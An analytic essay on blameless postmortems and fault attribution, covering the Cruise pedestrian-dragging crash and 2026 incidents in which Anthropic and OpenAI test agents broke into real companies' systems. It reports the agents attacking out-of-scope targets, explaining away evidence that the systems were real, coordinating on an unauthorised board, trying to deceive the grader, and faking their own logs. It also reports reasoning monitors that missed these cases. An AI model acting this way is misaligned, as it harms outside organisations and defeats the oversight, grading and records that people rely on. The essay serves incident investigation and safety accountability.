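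Software companies write *blameless postmortems* after outages. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) tells reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had, because engineers who expect punishment will hide details that their colleagues need. If an engineer deletes a live database, reviewers ask why a single command could do that and why the live system looked like the test system.

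One objection to these methods is that nobody ever seems to be at fault if every action made sense at the time and had causes higher up. A company could also publish a long list of system weaknesses to avoid discussing one reckless decision.

The usual reply is that explaining an action does not excuse it. Reason, who popularised the substitution test, also argued for a "just culture", in which an organisation tolerates honest mistakes but not recklessness. Annex 13 likewise leaves questions of fault to other proceedings. This reply is convincing only if somebody holds those proceedings. There is also a practical reason to record an AI agent's errors, since developers could retrain the agent to correct them.

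### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. Cruise published both reports in January 2024. The table assigns each phase of the incident to the environment or to the agent (the driving system).

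| Phase | Log evidence | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| A human driver in the next lane hits the woman and throws her into the taxi's path | Video from the taxi | Environment |
| The taxi hits her | Its speed fell only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before impact | Mainly environment |
| The taxi stops and misreads the impact as a side collision | The software's classification, compared with camera images of her legs | Agent |
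| The taxi pulls over, dragging her about 20 feet | Position and speed records, with a peak of 7.7 mph | Agent |

The small drop in speed suggests that the taxi had almost no time to brake once she was in its path, but it may have had reason to slow down earlier. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a careful driver would have responded to a pedestrian in the crosswalk, even one in the next lane. As in the Santa Monica case, the verdict depends on when the comparison with a reference driver begins.

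The misreading is easier to attribute to the driving system, because its data included evidence against its conclusion. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

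The misreading led the car to pull over, because the software was designed to move out of traffic after some collisions. A CAST reviewer would ask why the engineers chose that rule. It makes some sense after a minor bump, since a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash. But its safety depended on the software recognising what the car had hit. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a collision like this one.

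The logs recorded the dragging, and Cruise employees knew about it by the next morning, but some regulators did not learn of it promptly. According to Quinn Emanuel, employees tried to show officials the video instead of telling them about the dragging, and poor internet connections may have interrupted the playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it received the additional footage on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

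### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a July 2026 search of Anthropic's old security tests for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt wrongly said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

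The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
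- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. It mentioned blameless postmortems and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. However, it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone.

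In a later assessment, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It now attributed the incidents partly to the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Part of the evidence came from replays, in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the information it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless they were unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual tool responses to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly.

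The other two models also looked different after replays. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model, which had stopped in the recorded run, continued in most of its replays. The July review had treated its decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but it may have been luck.

The first search had also missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

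Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mainly blames internet access controls and its own failure to notice that the fictional company's name matched a real domain. It also says the instructions in that test gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Anthropic says none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both statements could be true, because giving the model an address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But a model that had the right address has less excuse for attacking a company with the same name. Outsiders would need the full prompt to judge this, and the one transcript Anthropic released comes from the Mythos 5 incident.

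### The Hugging Face incident

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

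Both reviews found that the test had encouraged the agents to look for other routes. The agents had to attack programs through a specified weakness, but many of the tasks seemed impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

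Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the incident. On 27 June, an alert led staff to unauthorised activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

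OpenAI faulted the agents as well as the set-up. It called the agents' conduct misaligned and attributed it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The set-up also had a very large effect on what the agents chose to do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, their tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell to less than a hundredth of its former level when they ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's public products.

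Wijk and colleagues provide the strongest evidence about those choices. The agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and many acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one other agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. The reviewers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to.

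The two reviews describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could deceive it. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It labeled deceiving the grader in this way as the main motive of about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as that of about 30. The reviewers had no time to check these classifications in detail. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test dishonestly.

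### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and agreed seven questions with them. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned repairs would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's own account begins in the spring. The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not query the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

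The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

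Some of the agents had also tested ways to falsify their own records, because they wrongly believed the grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. People who fear punishment can damage the record in much the same way, which is why blameless postmortems avoid creating that fear. Wijk and colleagues found false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. It is unclear whether the two reports describe the same logs.

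There was so much data that the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which created another weakness. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. It made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Anthropic found a related problem when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

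A victim's records can provide an independent check. OpenAI linked its own alert to the Hugging Face attack partly because the same credentials appeared in both companies' investigations. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's postmortem also supported OpenAI's claim that the agents were trying to solve the test and had no wish to cause damage. Hugging Face had little reason to excuse the agents. But in Anthropic's case, the first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

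A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. METR has also asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal that would cover the training that produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic is closer to that proposal. It lasts eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the incidents and confidential information from staff. But METR still needs the company's consent, which air accident investigators do not need from an airline.

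### Judging the decision to proceed

In each of these cases, a fault outside the agent's decisions made the harm possible: a human driver's collision, an open internet connection, or a badly contained test full of impossible tasks. As in the booking run, that fault and the agent's decision to go ahead need separate findings. The findings in the table about each decision are based on the agent's instructions and what it could see.

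| Agent | Instructions or design | What it could see | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driving system | Pull over after some collisions | The woman's legs, on a side camera | Error of perception, then a harmful manoeuvre |
| Opus 4.7 | No internet access; no stated limits on the search | The target was a real company | Error: it assumed that it had permission |
| Mythos 5 | The same | Repeated signs that the internet was real | More serious error: it explained the signs away |
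| Anthropic's research model | The same | Mostly signs of a real system, which it misread | Error in attacking, correct decision to stop |
| OpenAI's agents that joined knowingly | Use only the specified weakness | Hugging Face was outside the task | Violation |

These judgements are provisional because they rely on accounts published by companies with an interest in the result. The last is probably the firmest, because an agent that writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it has recorded evidence against itself. Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation are weaker evidence because they also excused its actions, and the replays gave reason to doubt them.

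The false instruction still partly excuses Anthropic's models. Security tests often contain realistic targets, so a model that had been told it was in a simulation had some reason to doubt the first signs of a real system. This excuse weakened as the signs accumulated. OpenAI's agents had no such excuse, because being given an impossible task did not permit them to attack another company.

None of this makes the people who built the tests less responsible, since they could have disconnected the machines, removed the impossible tasks or acted on the first alert. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A list of permitted systems would also help reviewers, because if an agent went beyond it, they could not blame unclear limits.
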